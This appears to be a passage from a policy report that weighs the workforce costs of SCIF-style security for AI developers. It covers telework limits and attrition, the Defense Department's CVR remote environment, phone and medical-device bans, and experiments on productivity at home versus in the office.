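The order could have had the opposite effect on the intelligence agencies. Staff in a SCIF had little telework to lose, while the civilian agencies that had been hiring the DIA's contracting officers could no longer offer them full-time work from home. If Kirchhofer and Mumford were right, departures to those agencies should have slowed after the spring of 2025. The order did not cover private employers, so they would have continued to draw software engineers away.

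Buyouts and staff cuts make this prediction almost impossible to check. In early February 2025 the CIA's new director offered staff the chance to resign and keep their pay through September (O'Neill, 2025, *Trump's misguided CIA overhaul puts national security at risk*). Hartman told Congress that the NSA faced an 8% personnel cut within 90 days. He said that everyone leaving had chosen to go, and that most were eligible to retire and did so through a programme that offered better terms. An 8% loss in three months, on top of normal turnover, would hide any change that came from telework.

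Officials from some defense components had told GAO that telework persuaded staff who could retire to stay longer. Those staff lost telework in the same months that the government offered them money to leave. Both changes may have contributed to departures in 2025, and payroll records will not show how much each did. GAO's interviews will not show this either, because they took place before the order had taken full effect. The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to set clear requirements for evaluating telework, though its officials were not sure that the revised policy would include any.

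### How much of the attrition telework limits explain

Retirement is the explanation that agency leaders gave most often. In 2023 the NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, said the agency would probably hire half its civilian workforce over the next five years, because people it had hired in the late 1980s were becoming eligible to retire (Federal News Network, *Amid historic hiring surge, NSA considers hybrid, unclassified work options*, 2023). But about 85% of the NSA's staff had joined after September 2001, according to Defense One's *NSA woos talent with flexibility in workday, careers, director says* (2023), so the late-1980s recruits made up at most about 15% of the workforce. The rest of the hiring must be due to growth, later recruits retiring, and people quitting. The CIA also had a wave of retirements in 2021 and 2022, according to Fox News' *Ratcliffe shrugs off concerns about potential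 threat of fired agents*.

Burnout and the labour market also affected attrition. Kristina Walter, who ran the NSA's workforce programme, told Defense One that burnout was high and that competition for talent had never been fiercer. She said the agency had created hybrid options because "the workforce is demanding it", and it also gave staff three hours a week for health programmes and kept in touch with former employees who might return. The drop in attrition that the NSA announced in 2024 followed these changes and a cooler technology job market, so hybrid work can explain only part of it.

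The DIA's HR survey allows a rough estimate. If 21% of staff planned to leave and 19% of those cited inflexible arrangements, then about 4% of the office both wanted to go and blamed the lack of flexibility at least in part:

0.21 × 0.19 ≈ 0.04.

Adding everyone who cited the commute, and assuming that nobody cited both, raises this figure to 8.6%. Not everyone who plans to leave does. If half did, telework limits would have contributed to the departure of 2 to 4% of the office in a year. This is an order-of-magnitude estimate from one office in an unusual year, and many of these people also had other reasons to leave. The true figure could have been higher by 2022, when the DIA's competitors had made telework permanent.

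It seems plausible that on-site-only work adds a few percentage points a year to attrition among support staff, which is consistent with officials' accounts. For mission staff, the evidence is compatible with almost no effect. Engineers and hackers fall somewhere between. They had many outside offers, but they were already leaving at high rates when most of those offers were also for office jobs.

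An AI developer's researchers are more like the DIA's contracting officers than its analysts, because rivals want their specific skills. A government clearance also helps keep people in cleared jobs, since it is worth money to other cleared employers, many of whom also require on-site work. The internal vetting that the *SL5 Standard* describes would have no such value elsewhere. If only one company adopted an on-site-only rule, its researchers could move to a competitor and keep working some days from home in the same specialism. Fewer would probably leave if every leading developer adopted the rule, because they would have to give up frontier work to escape it.

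## Which work could leave the secure site

The share of working hours that staff must spend inside an approved site affects how much output a closure stops and how many people have a reason to quit. If an on-site-only rule covers a tenth of an organisation's hours, most people can arrange their weeks much as before, but if it covers nine-tenths, nearly everyone has to live within reach of an approved building. US agencies had little need to work out this share until 2020, when they had to decide within weeks which tasks staff could do at home.

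Before then, intelligence agencies in effect treated the share as close to 100%. In fiscal year 2018, one person at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was eligible to telework, and 93 CIA employees and 54 FBI employees teleworked at least once, according to government personnel figures that Federal News Network reported.

These counts show what the agencies permitted, which may differ from how much of the work was secret. In May 2020 Bill Evanina, then the government's head of counterintelligence, told an industry webinar that a top-secret clearance did not stop someone from doing "a percentage of your job" at home, though he did not say what percentage. Chris Bellios of the contractor Hexagon Federal blamed some of the problem on the government classifying too much. If he was right, some work stayed on site only because someone had over-classified a document.

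### The Commercial Virtual Remote environment

The Defense Department had more unclassified work to send home than the intelligence agencies, but it lacked the equipment to do it. *DOD Seeing Enormous Jump in Telework, Remote Collaboration* (Vergun, 2020) reports that about 95,000 of its people teleworked before the pandemic and more than a million did by 16 June 2020. The Air Force's remote-access system could handle 10,000 users before the pandemic, and when far more tried to connect, many got slow or unreliable service (Sixteenth Air Force, *DoD CIO Launches New Cloud Computing Services for Air Force Teleworkers*). In FedTech's *Hello, DoD365; Goodbye, CVR. DOD Presents New Remote Possibilities* (2021), Danielle Metz, the department's deputy chief information officer, gave a security reason for hurrying, which was to avoid "shadow IT", the unapproved tools that staff find for themselves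 when official ones fail.

On 27 March 2020 the department launched the Commercial Virtual Remote environment (CVR), a temporary, defense-only version of Microsoft's commercial chat, meeting and file-storage services. Because CVR ran in a commercial cloud outside the department's network, people at home could reach it over an ordinary internet connection, on their own computers if necessary. By 13 April the department had activated more than 900,000 accounts, over 250,000 of them in a single day, according to the transcript *Defense Department CIO and Joint Staff CIO Brief Reporters*. Only 78,000 people were logged in that morning.

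Sources disagree on how large the platform became. Vergun gives 3.2 million accounts created by the summer of 2020, Federal News Network gives 2.3 million users at the peak, and FedScoop's *DOD switches off its temporary teleworking platform used by millions* gives nearly 1.5 million. Accounts would outnumber users anyway, because the Navy issued a separate account for each role a person held, such as reservist and contractor.

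CVR was for unclassified work only. The U.S. Navy's *DOD Commercial Virtual Remote (CVR) Collaboration Environment* (2020) allowed much of the government's controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires agencies to protect. It barred law-enforcement data, most personal data, and several kinds of technical information, including anything on naval nuclear propulsion. If barred material reached someone's own phone or laptop, the Navy could inspect and wipe the device. The department planned to delete everything on CVR when the emergency ended, so staff had to save official records elsewhere.

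CVR changed almost nothing for an analyst whose material was all secret. It helped people whose jobs mixed secret work with ordinary meetings, drafting and administration, but even they had trouble using it at the office. The Navy's office network did not carry CVR's audio or video at first, so someone who had gone to her desk to read a classified file could not join colleagues at home in a CVR video meeting.

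Security worries followed quickly. At the April briefing, Lieutenant General Bradford Shwedo reported a surge in COVID-themed spear phishing, which uses tailored fake messages to trick people into giving attackers access. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of Access to Department of Defense Information Technology and Communications* (2021) found that some staff had used unauthorised video applications and that 9,666 survey respondents had used personal printers for official work, which the department did not allow. According to HSToday, auditors also found that Army, Navy and Air Force staff had teleworked without approved agreements, and that the audited organisations had applied required network protections inconsistently.

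CVR met only the lowest of the department's security ratings for cloud services, which is normally meant for public or non-critical information, but the chief information officer had temporarily allowed some controlled information on it. The Marine Corps kept most of its people off CVR and worked on a more secure replacement, according to its notice (U.S. Marine Corps, 2021).

The department shut CVR down on 15 June 2021, after several extensions. Its replacement, DoD365, is a set of Microsoft 365 systems that the military services and agencies run separately and that are approved for the most sensitive unclassified information. About 80% of the workforce had already moved by the shutdown, Metz told Federal News Network. The Navy's version gave up some convenience for security. The U.S. Navy's *Commercial Virtual Remote (CVR) Teams Sunset* (2021) required staff to log in with a government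 identity card and blocked downloads when they connected over the ordinary internet. Secret work remained on separate networks.

### How many people still had to come in

The inspector general's survey gives a rough idea of how many defense staff had to work on site to do classified work. Auditors invited 269,282 people to describe their work between March and August 2020, and 56,057 replied. Of those who reported their telework status, 55.8% teleworked full time, 32.5% part time and 11.8% not at all.

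The auditors asked the 17,733 part-time teleworkers why they had not worked from home all week, and let them choose several reasons. Of these, 5,792 chose working in shifts, 4,864 chose needing documents or resources at the worksite, and 4,755 chose needing classified information or systems. The last group is 27% of the part-time teleworkers and about 9% of everyone who reported a status.

That 9% is a minimum for the sample. People who never teleworked could answer that their work was impossible at home or that they were ineligible, and the auditors did not separate those with secret work from the mechanics, police officers and grocery staff who gave the same answers. Adding everyone who gave either answer to the 9% brings the total to about 18%.

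Both figures count people rather than hours, so neither is the share of work covered. The respondents also seem unusually used to telework. Two-thirds said they had teleworked at least occasionally before the pandemic, which is hard to reconcile with a department-wide count of 95,000 unless the two sources define telework very differently. The figure for intelligence agencies would certainly be much higher than 18%.

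The comments also show that a telework rule applied to whole jobs can bar tasks that could be done remotely. One respondent's job description barred him from telework, although he estimated he could do about 80% of his tasks remotely with the equipment he already had.

### Moving unclassified work into ordinary buildings

Two years before the pandemic, Weinbaum and colleagues at RAND examined seven federal agencies that did some of their work outside government facilities, and interviewed staff at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Their report, *Moving to the Unclassified*, found no law against doing unclassified intelligence work outside a SCIF. The obstacles were the agencies' own policies and technology, and managers' doubts about employees they could not see.

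Agencies that move work out have to pay for remote log-on, collaboration tools and a way to transfer files between computer systems. They may save on utilities, staff turnover and security clearances, since people who do only unclassified work may not need them. Weinbaum and colleagues did not promise a net saving, and suggested that agencies decide on grounds such as mission and continuity. They also recommended written guides to what is classified, because staff without clear rules are more likely to put classified material on an ordinary computer.

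Linnebur, Callsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *The Future of the IC Workplace*, written for MITRE in the first year of the pandemic, that agencies should go further by including contractors and letting recruits work on unclassified tasks while they waited for clearance. They also proposed moving large parts of satellite-image analysis and open-source intelligence, which uses publicly available material, onto unclassified networks. Smaller teams in secure rooms would then combine the results with secret sources.

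Their paper also contains the nearest thing to an official figure for the share of work that could leave the secure site. In May 2020 the director of the National Reconnaissance Office told supervisors to develop enough unclassified projects to fill 20% of each employee's schedule. The 20% was a target, and nobody had measured how much of the agency's work was unclassified. The order may also have created work that would not otherwise have been a priority.

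Even one day a week of off-site work would save space. If everyone took that day on a staggered schedule and no one had a fixed desk, the same room could serve 25% more people. A SCIF costs roughly twice as much per square foot as a standard office, according to Linnebur and colleagues, and up to twice as much as a standard commercial building, according to James in the US Air Force journal *Æther*.

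Sorting the work is the difficult part. Linnebur and colleagues describe agencies that keep classified and unclassified files together on classified systems, so somebody has to extract the unclassified ones before anyone can use them elsewhere. Only a few approved people may move data between networks, using special procedures. The main risk is that someone who handles both kinds of material accidentally discloses a secret by putting it in the wrong place. A contractor or agency that has always worked inside a SCIF would have to pay for much of this sorting before it saved any space.

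### Letting staff reach classified systems from home

Another option is to give selected people approved equipment that connects to a classified network from home. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, did this in 2020. Shwedo told reporters that the command had raised the number of staff who could handle classified information at home from 261 to 404, and that a pilot programme had grown from one person to 492. If the two groups did not overlap, about 900 people could work this way, compared with the million defense staff teleworking by June.

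This lets a commander read an urgent report at night without driving to the base. Shwedo did not give costs or say how sensitive the information was. It probably did not require a SCIF, since an agency would have to inspect and adapt each house to provide that much protection. An agency may be able to afford that for a few senior people, but hardly for a whole workforce.

At levels 4 and 5 of RAND's framework, an AI developer could not allow home access to protected insights. It could allow this at level 3, but it would then accept more risk from state-backed attackers.

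### Shared and mobile secure rooms

A company can also bring the secure room closer to its staff. Building a private SCIF takes years and is often too expensive for a small firm, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*. The proposal cites a survey of more than 800 companies, published in January 2024, 44% of which ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. In the proposed pilot, an independent operator would run accredited rooms and networks that cleared companies and universities could share.

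The proposal estimates no cost to the government because it assumes that a commercial market will pay for the rooms. That assumption may be optimistic. Congress backed the idea in laws for fiscal years 2018 and 2022, but the federation reports little measurable progress since. One reason may be that the government accredits commercial facilities for individual customers and contracts, which suits a room used by one company better than a room shared by many.

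On 3 September 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced the Secure Space Network, a plan to build and deploy about 50 mobile SCIFs around the United States. They will go to military installations, industry sites and other places where suppliers need them, according to Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*. A company still needs its own facility clearance, which requires a government or contractor sponsor and a review of its ownership and management. Burkhart and colleagues, who are lawyers advising contractors, say it is unclear whether companies will have to pay to use the rooms.

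The network is meant to bring in new suppliers, and 50 rooms spread over a whole country will not shorten many commutes. But a small accredited room in a second city would let an employer recruit there without opening a full research site. The draft *SL5 Standard* already allows AI developers to have remote Red Zones of this kind. Under two-person integrity, an engineer who is her employer's only employee in that city could not work there alone, and rival developers would probably refuse to share a room.

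### When one person needs both

A job can be done anywhere if none of its work is protected, and should be done at the secure site if all of it is. Jobs with some protected work are harder to place, because the number of days someone must attend depends on when the protected tasks come up as well as how many there are.

Suppose that a researcher needs protected material for 20% of her hours. If she can save those tasks for one day, she has four days free to work elsewhere. Now suppose instead that the need arises unpredictably, with a one-in-five chance in each hour of an eight-hour day. The chance that a whole day passes without it is

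0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17,

or less than one day a week. The rule covers a fifth of her work on paper, but it would bring her to the site on more than four days out of five. If the chance is only 5% an hour, two-thirds of days are free of protected work, but she cannot know in advance which ones. On a day at home, she must then travel in or leave the task until tomorrow, and a colleague who needs her answer waits too.

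Real schedules are more flexible than this, since people can group some tasks and postpone others, although research that depends on quick exchanges is harder to group. An employer can reduce the penalty by keeping most staff outside and a smaller team inside, as MITRE suggested for intelligence analysis. The outside team then cannot see the full purpose of its work, and the inside team has to word its requests so that they reveal nothing sensitive.

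Whether work can be done off-site can depend as much on where the files are kept as on how secret they are. The Defense Intelligence Agency's HR staff had to come in because their ordinary software ran on a classified network. An AI developer that moved its whole code repository and chat system into a Red Zone would force its recruiters and web developers to come in too. It could avoid this by first separating out the protected code and discussions, though that takes engineers' time and someone has to keep the boundary up to date. Government agencies have classification guides to help decide what needs protection. An AI developer would have to write its own, for ideas that may be only a few weeks old, and a researcher working at home would have to apply them to every message she sent.

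## Phone and device bans inside secure rooms

Staff must normally leave phones, smartwatches and wireless earbuds outside a SCIF. These devices all contain a microphone and a radio, and phones also have cameras. Someone who tampers with one could overhear a conversation without the owner knowing.

### The rules and how they have changed

Concern about portable devices in secure rooms predates the modern smartphone. ODNI's *Portable Electronic Devices in Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2005), a set of guidelines, notes, as a reason to control them, that many contain processors able to interact electrically or optically with the computers in the room.

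In November 2017 the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the government's classified computer systems, issued a directive on mobile devices. ExecutiveGov's *New policy addresses mobile device use in secure DoD spaces* describes what appears to be the same policy, under which employees, contractors and visitors needed approval to take a mobile device into a secure space. The approving official had to justify the approval by the needs of the mission. Testing, training and research could qualify, but staying in touch with family was not a listed reason.

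The Pentagon tightened its phone rules in May 2018 after considering a building-wide ban. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis was mainly worried that a device would record something in a secure room and then leave with its owner, according to Stars and Stripes' *Mattis won't ban cellphones from Pentagon*. The final memo mostly enforced the long-standing practice of leaving phones in containers outside secure areas (Baldor, 2018, *AP report*). It added random inspections, and violators could lose their clearance or building access. Staff could still use phones in corridors and in offices with no classified material.

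The Pentagon's ban covered phones, laptops, tablets, smartwatches and other wireless devices with their own power supply, and it applied to staff, contractors and visitors, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Bans Personal Devices from Classified Areas* (2018). Senior officials could get approval for a government-issued device with its camera, microphone and wireless functions disabled, but there were no exceptions for personal phones.

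These rules seem to have changed little since. STIG Viewer's *Information Assurance* (2025), a copy of a Defense Department inspection checklist, still lists an unreviewed wireless device near classified work as a security failing and cites the 2017 directive. The larger change in 2025 was to the building standards. Three lawyers who advise on government leases call it the biggest revision of SCIF standards in 15 years (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, *Leasing SCIF Space*, 2025). The new standards require radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors, and many existing rooms may need a complete rebuild. Contractors have four to five years to comply, and staff will need somewhere else to work during construction.

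The lawyers report no change to the rules on phones. Better shielding would not make phones acceptable, because a phone can record inside a shielded room and transmit the recording after its owner leaves.

The number of people under a device ban also depends on who shares the room. In 2026 the Pentagon turned its press office into a SCIF because speechwriters who handle classified material had moved in, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Pentagon bans journalists from press office, designating it a classified space*. The speechwriters no longer need to go to a separate secured room, but the press officers, whose job is to talk to reporters, now work in a SCIF, presumably without their mobile phones. An AI developer that seats recruiters or product staff in a Red Zone, the hardened area that the draft *SL5 Standard* proposes, would impose the same burden on people who may not need to be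 there.

### A day without a phone

An engineer who has to leave her phone, watch and earbuds in a locker may still be able to listen to music at work. *Use of Wearable Devices DoD Accredited Spaces* (2016), a memo from the Defense Department's chief information officer, allowed headphones in secure rooms if they had no microphone, noise cancellation or USB connection. Those conditions exclude most wireless earbuds, and she would also need something to play the music on.

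If a child's school calls a worker's mobile at eleven while it is in the locker, she won't find out until lunch unless the room has an outside line and the school has the number. If she expects a call from a doctor, she has to guess when it will come or keep going out to check. She may have to go out again to log in to her bank if it sends a code by text message. An employer can avoid that problem for its own systems by issuing approved login cards or tokens.

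Many of these trips end in a corridor. Baldor describes Pentagon workers huddled near doorways, in the courtyard and in outer offices where they could get a signal. The Pentagon has plenty of unclassified space for this, but in a building that is secure throughout, workers might have to go to the car park to make a call.

*Reimagining the SCIF Life* (2023), a paper by members of the intelligence industry association INSA, recommends phone lockers that staff can reach during breaks, soundproof booths with open phone lines, mobile phone zones inside buildings, and access to personal email so that people can hear from doctors, schools and carers. Most of these would cost little compared with the secure room itself. The *SL5 Standard* bans microphones in a Red Zone, so an AI developer would have to put the booths just outside it.

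### Hearing aids, insulin pumps and heart monitors

A device ban can keep someone who depends on a medical device out of a job. Modern hearing aids and insulin pumps often have radios, and some work with an app on the wearer's phone.

Hearing aids were a particular problem for the NSA. In 2019 manufacturers began adding two-way Bluetooth audio, which lets the wearer take phone calls but also puts a wireless microphone in the room. Staff who upgraded their hearing aids needed approval, and many were refused, according to NSA's *Agency, Audiologist Solve Hearing Aid Security Concern* (2024). An audiologist at a military hospital noticed patients returning new hearing aids because they could not wear them at work. Some NSA jobs consist of listening to recordings, so a refusal could leave an employee unable to do the job.

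The agency's research laboratory tested the devices, which was hard because manufacturers keep most technical details secret. One large manufacturer then offered software that let only the audiologist switch off the two-way audio. In early 2023, more than three years after the problem appeared, the NSA began to allow that company's Bluetooth hearing aids, subject to individual approval.

Phonak now makes a range of hearing aids whose wireless functions an audiologist can disable in their built-in software, according to *Hearing technology for high-security environments* (Spisak, 2026). Spisak is a marketing manager at Phonak, so her description is partly advertising. She says that before such options existed, people had to take out their hearing aids or wear basic ones that worked less well.

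ODNI's *Electronic Medical Devices*, a directive issued in April 2024, requires agencies to make "every reasonable effort" to permit medical devices in government SCIFs if the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared or approved them. Nobody may bring one in without prior approval. At least two officials review each request, including one from security and one who knows about accessibility, and the agency must answer within 30 days, or sooner if the case is urgent. An approval normally lasts at least a year. An employee whose request is denied can appeal once, and the agency must respond within 15 days. Someone who appeals immediately could therefore wait up to 45 days in total.

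She may have to repeat the process, because any change in an approved device's capabilities requires a new request. On a plain reading, that includes a software update that adds a wireless feature. The directive does not cover ordinary fitness trackers, though an agency may still approve one if a clinician recommends it in writing.

Medical devices that need a phone to work are harder to accommodate. ATARC's *The Future of Secure Work* (2024), a working group's paper on medical devices, includes guidance from the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. The guidance does not restrict medical devices themselves, but it bars any mobile device paired with them from secure space. A diabetic whose glucose monitor sends readings and alarms to her phone could wear the monitor but would miss the alarms unless her clinic could supply a separate receiver that the site would approve.

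ATARC also describes the conditions for bringing in riskier devices. The owner, who may need the device to stay alive, must have training every year and sign an agreement that lets the government seize the device for forensic examination, with no liability for damage.

GAO, the government's audit office, found the older arrangements inconsistent in *Federal Real Property* (2024), for which it visited 22 SCIFs at nine facilities and interviewed officials at ten agencies. It reported that ODNI had given agencies limited guidance on assessing medical devices, and that agencies had trouble with differences between SCIFs, with accepting each other's approvals and with changing technology. ODNI's directive came three months after the public version of the report and sets rules meant to address several of these problems. It also requires agencies to collect figures for an annual report, which could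 show whether they meet the 30-day limit.

The medical device directive's future is less certain. It cites a 2021 executive order on diversity and accessibility that the president repealed in January 2025. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the repeal in an amendment to a different directive. ODNI still listed the medical device directive in July 2026, though it had said that its policies were under review for compliance with executive direction.

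The directive does not cover a private company's Red Zone. An AI developer would have to write its own procedure and decide who is qualified to test a pacemaker or an insulin pump. With only one site and one security chief, it could probably answer requests faster than an intelligence agency, but it would not have the NSA's laboratory.

### Effects on recruitment, morale and health

The evidence on recruitment consists mostly of opinions. "It is very hard to attract talent to do work in a SCIF," one manager told an INSA forum, when people can work from home, avoid clearance restrictions and earn much more elsewhere. The manager did not mention phones separately. INSA recommends a bonus of about 25% of salary for people who spend at least three-quarters of the month in a SCIF. It does not explain how it arrived at that figure, and the bonus would compensate for all the drawbacks of SCIF work,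 including the lack of telework.

INSA also reports that the rules for registering medical devices vary between agencies and buildings, and that some sites have misstated their own policy. Some people decline site visits because they do not know whether they will be let in or because they find the process humiliating. Recruitment figures would not count people who never apply for these reasons.

ATARC's working group argues that separating people from prescribed devices creates medical risks and possible legal liability, but it does not count cases of harm. It also notes that veterans have brought many more hearing aids into the workplace, and argues that a ban keeps the most experienced employees from contributing fully. These problems may matter less to AI developers, whose researchers tend to be younger than intelligence officers, although insulin pumps and glucose monitors are common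 at any age.

### How much time the ban might take

INSA noted in 2023 that studies of remote work and work-life balance had not specifically covered cleared intelligence staff. Its paper gives no figure for the time people lose to lockers and trips outside, so the estimate below relies on assumptions.

The cost of an exit is the time it takes to walk to the locker, get the phone, and return through the secure door. The call itself does not count, since it would take as long at an ordinary desk. Trips that coincide with lunch or coffee do not count either. In an eight-hour day of 480 minutes,

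share of the day lost = exits per day × minutes per exit ÷ 480.

| | Low case (assumed) | High case (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra exits per day | 2 | 5 |
| Minutes per exit | 5 | 12 |
| Minutes lost per day | 10 | 60 |
| Share of the day | 2.1% | 12.5% |
| Yearly cost at $75 an hour | $3,250 | $19,500 |

The last row uses the same illustrative hourly cost as the estimate for idle contractors and assumes 52 weeks of 40 hours. Most people would probably be near the low case, because they can save their calls for breaks. The high case might apply to a parent with a sick child, or to people in a large building with the lockers at the far end. Even the low case exceeds the 1.25% of payroll a year estimated earlier for a six-month half-closure once every twenty years.

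Two-person integrity, the rule that nobody may be alone with the protected material, could considerably increase the time lost. If two people are working in a Red Zone and one goes out to take a call, the other has to leave too. Each then loses time to both people's exits, which doubles the shares of time lost to 4.2% and 25%, and the person not on the call also loses the time it takes. A third authorised person in the room removes the problem, so the rule would mainly affect small teams and people working late.

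The ban also prevents interruptions from phones. If it spares a researcher ten minutes a day of messages and news alerts, it breaks even in the low case, but it would have to save a full hour a day in the high case. Saving ten minutes seems quite plausible. But some people could get much of this benefit by silencing their phones, and messages from colleagues would still arrive on the internal network. People waiting for news from a hospital may concentrate worse without a phone.

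An AI developer could measure the effect of a phone ban before building any secure rooms. It could ask some teams to lock their phones away in alternate weeks, count exits from door-badge records, and compare how much work the teams finished with and without their phones. An agency with electronic locks could also use badge records to replace the table's assumed number of exits with a measured one.

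A developer might face a device ban without any on-site-only rule, since RAND's device ban begins at level 3 and its limits on where staff can work begin only at level 4. For a company that already met level 3, moving staff into approved offices would add little to the burden of the ban beyond longer walks to the lockers and stricter checks at the door.

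## What experiments show about output at home and in the office

An on-site-only rule may offset some of its drawbacks if people get more done when they sit together. Executives who call staff back to the office often say they do, and economists have tested the claim many times. Their estimates of the effect of working at home range from a 13% gain in output to a loss of nearly a fifth. Much of that range comes from differences in the work, the workers and the number of days they spent at home.

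### Why a simple comparison misleads

Simply comparing the output of people at home with that of people in the office is misleading, because people usually choose where they work, and those who choose home differ from those who choose the office. *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development* (Atkin, Schoar and Shinde, 2023) summarizes research by Emanuel and Harrington on a US company whose call-centre staff all worked from home when the pandemic closed its offices. Those who had worked in the office still outperformed those who had always been remote, and since both groups were now at home, location could not explain the gap.

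Economists call a gap of this kind a selection effect. A treatment effect is the change in a given person's output caused by where they work. An employer considering an on-site-only rule needs to know the treatment effect, because the rule would change where its current employees work.

A randomized trial isolates the treatment effect by letting a lottery decide who works where. With enough people, the two groups start out alike, so a later difference between them must come from the place. Where nobody can run a lottery, researchers look for a sudden change that staff did not choose, such as the office closures of March 2020, and compare the same people before and after. Anything else that changed that month then becomes a rival explanation. To remove it, they can compare a group that the change affected strongly with a similar group that it affected little:

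effect = change in the strongly affected group − change in the little affected group.

This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out whatever hit both groups equally. It assumes that the two would otherwise have moved in step.

Atkin and colleagues designed a trial to measure both how working at home affects output and whether people who prefer home differ in productivity from those who prefer the office. From January 2017 they ran their own data-entry business in Chennai, India, and hired 235 people for eight weeks at 35 hours a week. Applicants said where they would rather work, and then a lottery assigned them to home or the office. Everyone had the same kind of laptop, tasks and pay scale, and software counted correct entries per minute.

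In one experiment, people randomly assigned to work from home were 18% less productive than those assigned to the office. Two-thirds of the gap was there on the first day, and the rest appeared because office staff learned faster. The gap was wider for harder tasks.

Those who had asked to work at home were 12% faster at typing tests before the job began, but they also lost more by being there: 27%, against 13% for people who preferred the office. Suppose everyone had simply got their wish. Home staff would then have worked at about

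1.12 × 0.73 ≈ 0.82

of the office staff's speed. An observer would have seen an 18% gap and missed the fact that working at home was costing these particular people 27%. Part of the reason is that staff with children or relatives to look after had more cause to choose home and more distractions once there.

In an early round of the trial, 40 of the 50 people who preferred to work from home but were assigned to the office quit when they learned of the assignment. The economists then screened applicants more strictly and offered about a week's pay to anyone who stayed through the first week, and the difference in departures between the home and office groups disappeared. The productivity figures come from these later rounds.

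### The whole week at home

The best-known trial of home working found the opposite of the Chennai result. *Does Working from Home Work?* (Bloom, Liang and colleagues, 2014) reports on a trial at Ctrip, a Chinese travel agency with 16,000 employees, which randomly assigned call-centre volunteers to work at home or in the office for nine months. Those at home, who still came in one day a week, performed 13% better. Nine points of the gain came from more minutes on the phone per shift, because they took fewer breaks and sick days, and four came from more calls per minute, attributed to quieter surroundings.

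According to an earlier version under the same title (Bloom, Liang and colleagues, 2013), Ctrip then offered home working to the whole firm and let the people in the trial choose again. More than half switched, and the gain from home working rose to 22%, presumably because people who had found that they worked badly at home went back to the office. Home workers were less likely to quit, but they were promoted less often than office staff with the same performance.

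Atkin and colleagues explain the large gap between the Ctrip and Chennai results by differences in the workers and their homes. Ctrip admitted only people with a private room at home and at least six months in the job, so its participants already had office habits. Many of the Chennai recruits had never held a formal office job, and they worked in crowded, noisy homes. Interruptions also explain why people worked more slowly at home in West Bengal, where Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) offered short-term data-entry jobs to 1,670 households. About 48% took up a job that a woman could do at home while minding children, compared with 15% for an office job.

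*Work-From-Anywhere* (Choudhury, Foroughi and Larson, 2021), often cited in favour of remote work, studied US patent examiners who already worked from home and then gained the right to live wherever they liked. Their output rose by 4.4% with no fall in quality. Managers and the examiners' union negotiated the timing of the change, so individual examiners could not choose it. The result suggests that the freedom to live far away has value beyond that of working from home, and an on-site-only rule would remove it. But the study did not compare home with the office, and examiners work mostly alone, so it cannot show what an extra office day would do for a team.

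Among the studies of fully remote work, *Work from Home & Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2022) comes closest to technology work. From April 2019 to August 2020, it followed 10,384 people in the research and development arm of HCL Technologies, an Indian company that provides IT services and product development to other firms. HCL sent everyone home in March 2020. The company measured output as the share of a monthly target that each person completed, counting only work that met quality standards. Software on its computers logged the hours people actually worked.

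Output fell by only half a percentage point in the estimate that Gibbs and colleagues prefer. Active working time rose by 1.6 to 2.1 hours a day, from about five. Staff met the same targets by working longer, so output per hour fell by 8 to 19%. The peer-reviewed version, *Work from Home and Productivity* (Gibbs, Mengel and Siemroth, 2023), gives the same range.

For 914 of the staff, HCL also had records of calendars, calls and email. Time in unbroken blocks of at least two hours fell from 34.5 to 32.7 hours a week. Meetings involving the manager became more frequent, while private meetings with the manager became less frequent. People with children at home lost more productivity than those without, who also lost some. Output fell slightly among people new to the company and held steady among those who had been there longer.

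The study's result is hard to apply elsewhere for two reasons. Everybody went home at once, which left no office group for comparison, although the drop in productivity came with the move home and did not follow the rise and fall of infections. Most people also hit exactly 100% of their target both before and after the move, so a change in productivity could hardly show up except in their hours. A company that pays salaries might not have noticed a loss, because its staff made up for it by working in the evenings.

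### One or two days at home

Most people who work from home do so for only part of the week. Ctrip, now called Trip.com, tested that arrangement too, with staff much more like those of a technology firm. *Hybrid working from home improves retention without damaging performance* (Bloom, Han and Liang, 2024) covers 1,612 engineers, marketers and finance staff, all graduates, including 395 managers. From August 2021 to January 2022, those born on odd-numbered days could work at home on Wednesdays and Fridays, while those born on even-numbered days came to the office all week.

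At the company, managers and colleagues grade every employee every six months in a review that determines pay. Over two years, the two groups' average grades never differed by more than 0.06 on a five-point scale, and the margin of error in all four reviews excluded a gap as large as 0.15 points. Bloom and colleagues also found no difference in the reviews' separate scores for activities such as innovation, leadership and development. Promotion rates looked similar, though in two of the four periods the data could not exclude a gap of two percentage points.

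The company also counted the lines of code that each of the 653 engineers submitted per day. The economists ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out an effect of a chosen size. The data ruled out the size they chose, 10% of the average or 29 lines a day, but an effect of 3 or 5% could have gone undetected. Lines of code are also a crude measure of output, since a good engineer may solve a problem by deleting code.

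The clearest effect was on quitting, which fell by a third. Quitting matters for output because each person who leaves takes skills with them, and the company estimates that replacing one costs about $20,000.

The trial tested a milder change than its design suggests. About 55% of the people who had volunteered early took a given home day, and about 40% of the others, which averages out at 0.9 home days a week:

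(518 × 0.55 + 1,094 × 0.40) ÷ 1,612 × 2 ≈ 0.9.

In effect, the trial compared five office days a week with about four. Trip.com left out interns and new hires on probation because it thought they needed to learn on site. Bloom and colleagues expect the result to hold for schedules with two or four office days, but are unsure about one day or fewer.

The trial's design also limits what it can show about a company-wide rule. The lottery assigned people by birthday, so teammates could end up in different groups, and someone who had to come in on a Friday would have found some neighbouring desks empty. If those absences slowed people in the office as much as people at home, the two groups would still have scored the same, and the comparison would not have revealed the loss. Requiring everyone to come in could therefore bring larger gains than the trial could detect.

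### Sitting next to teammates

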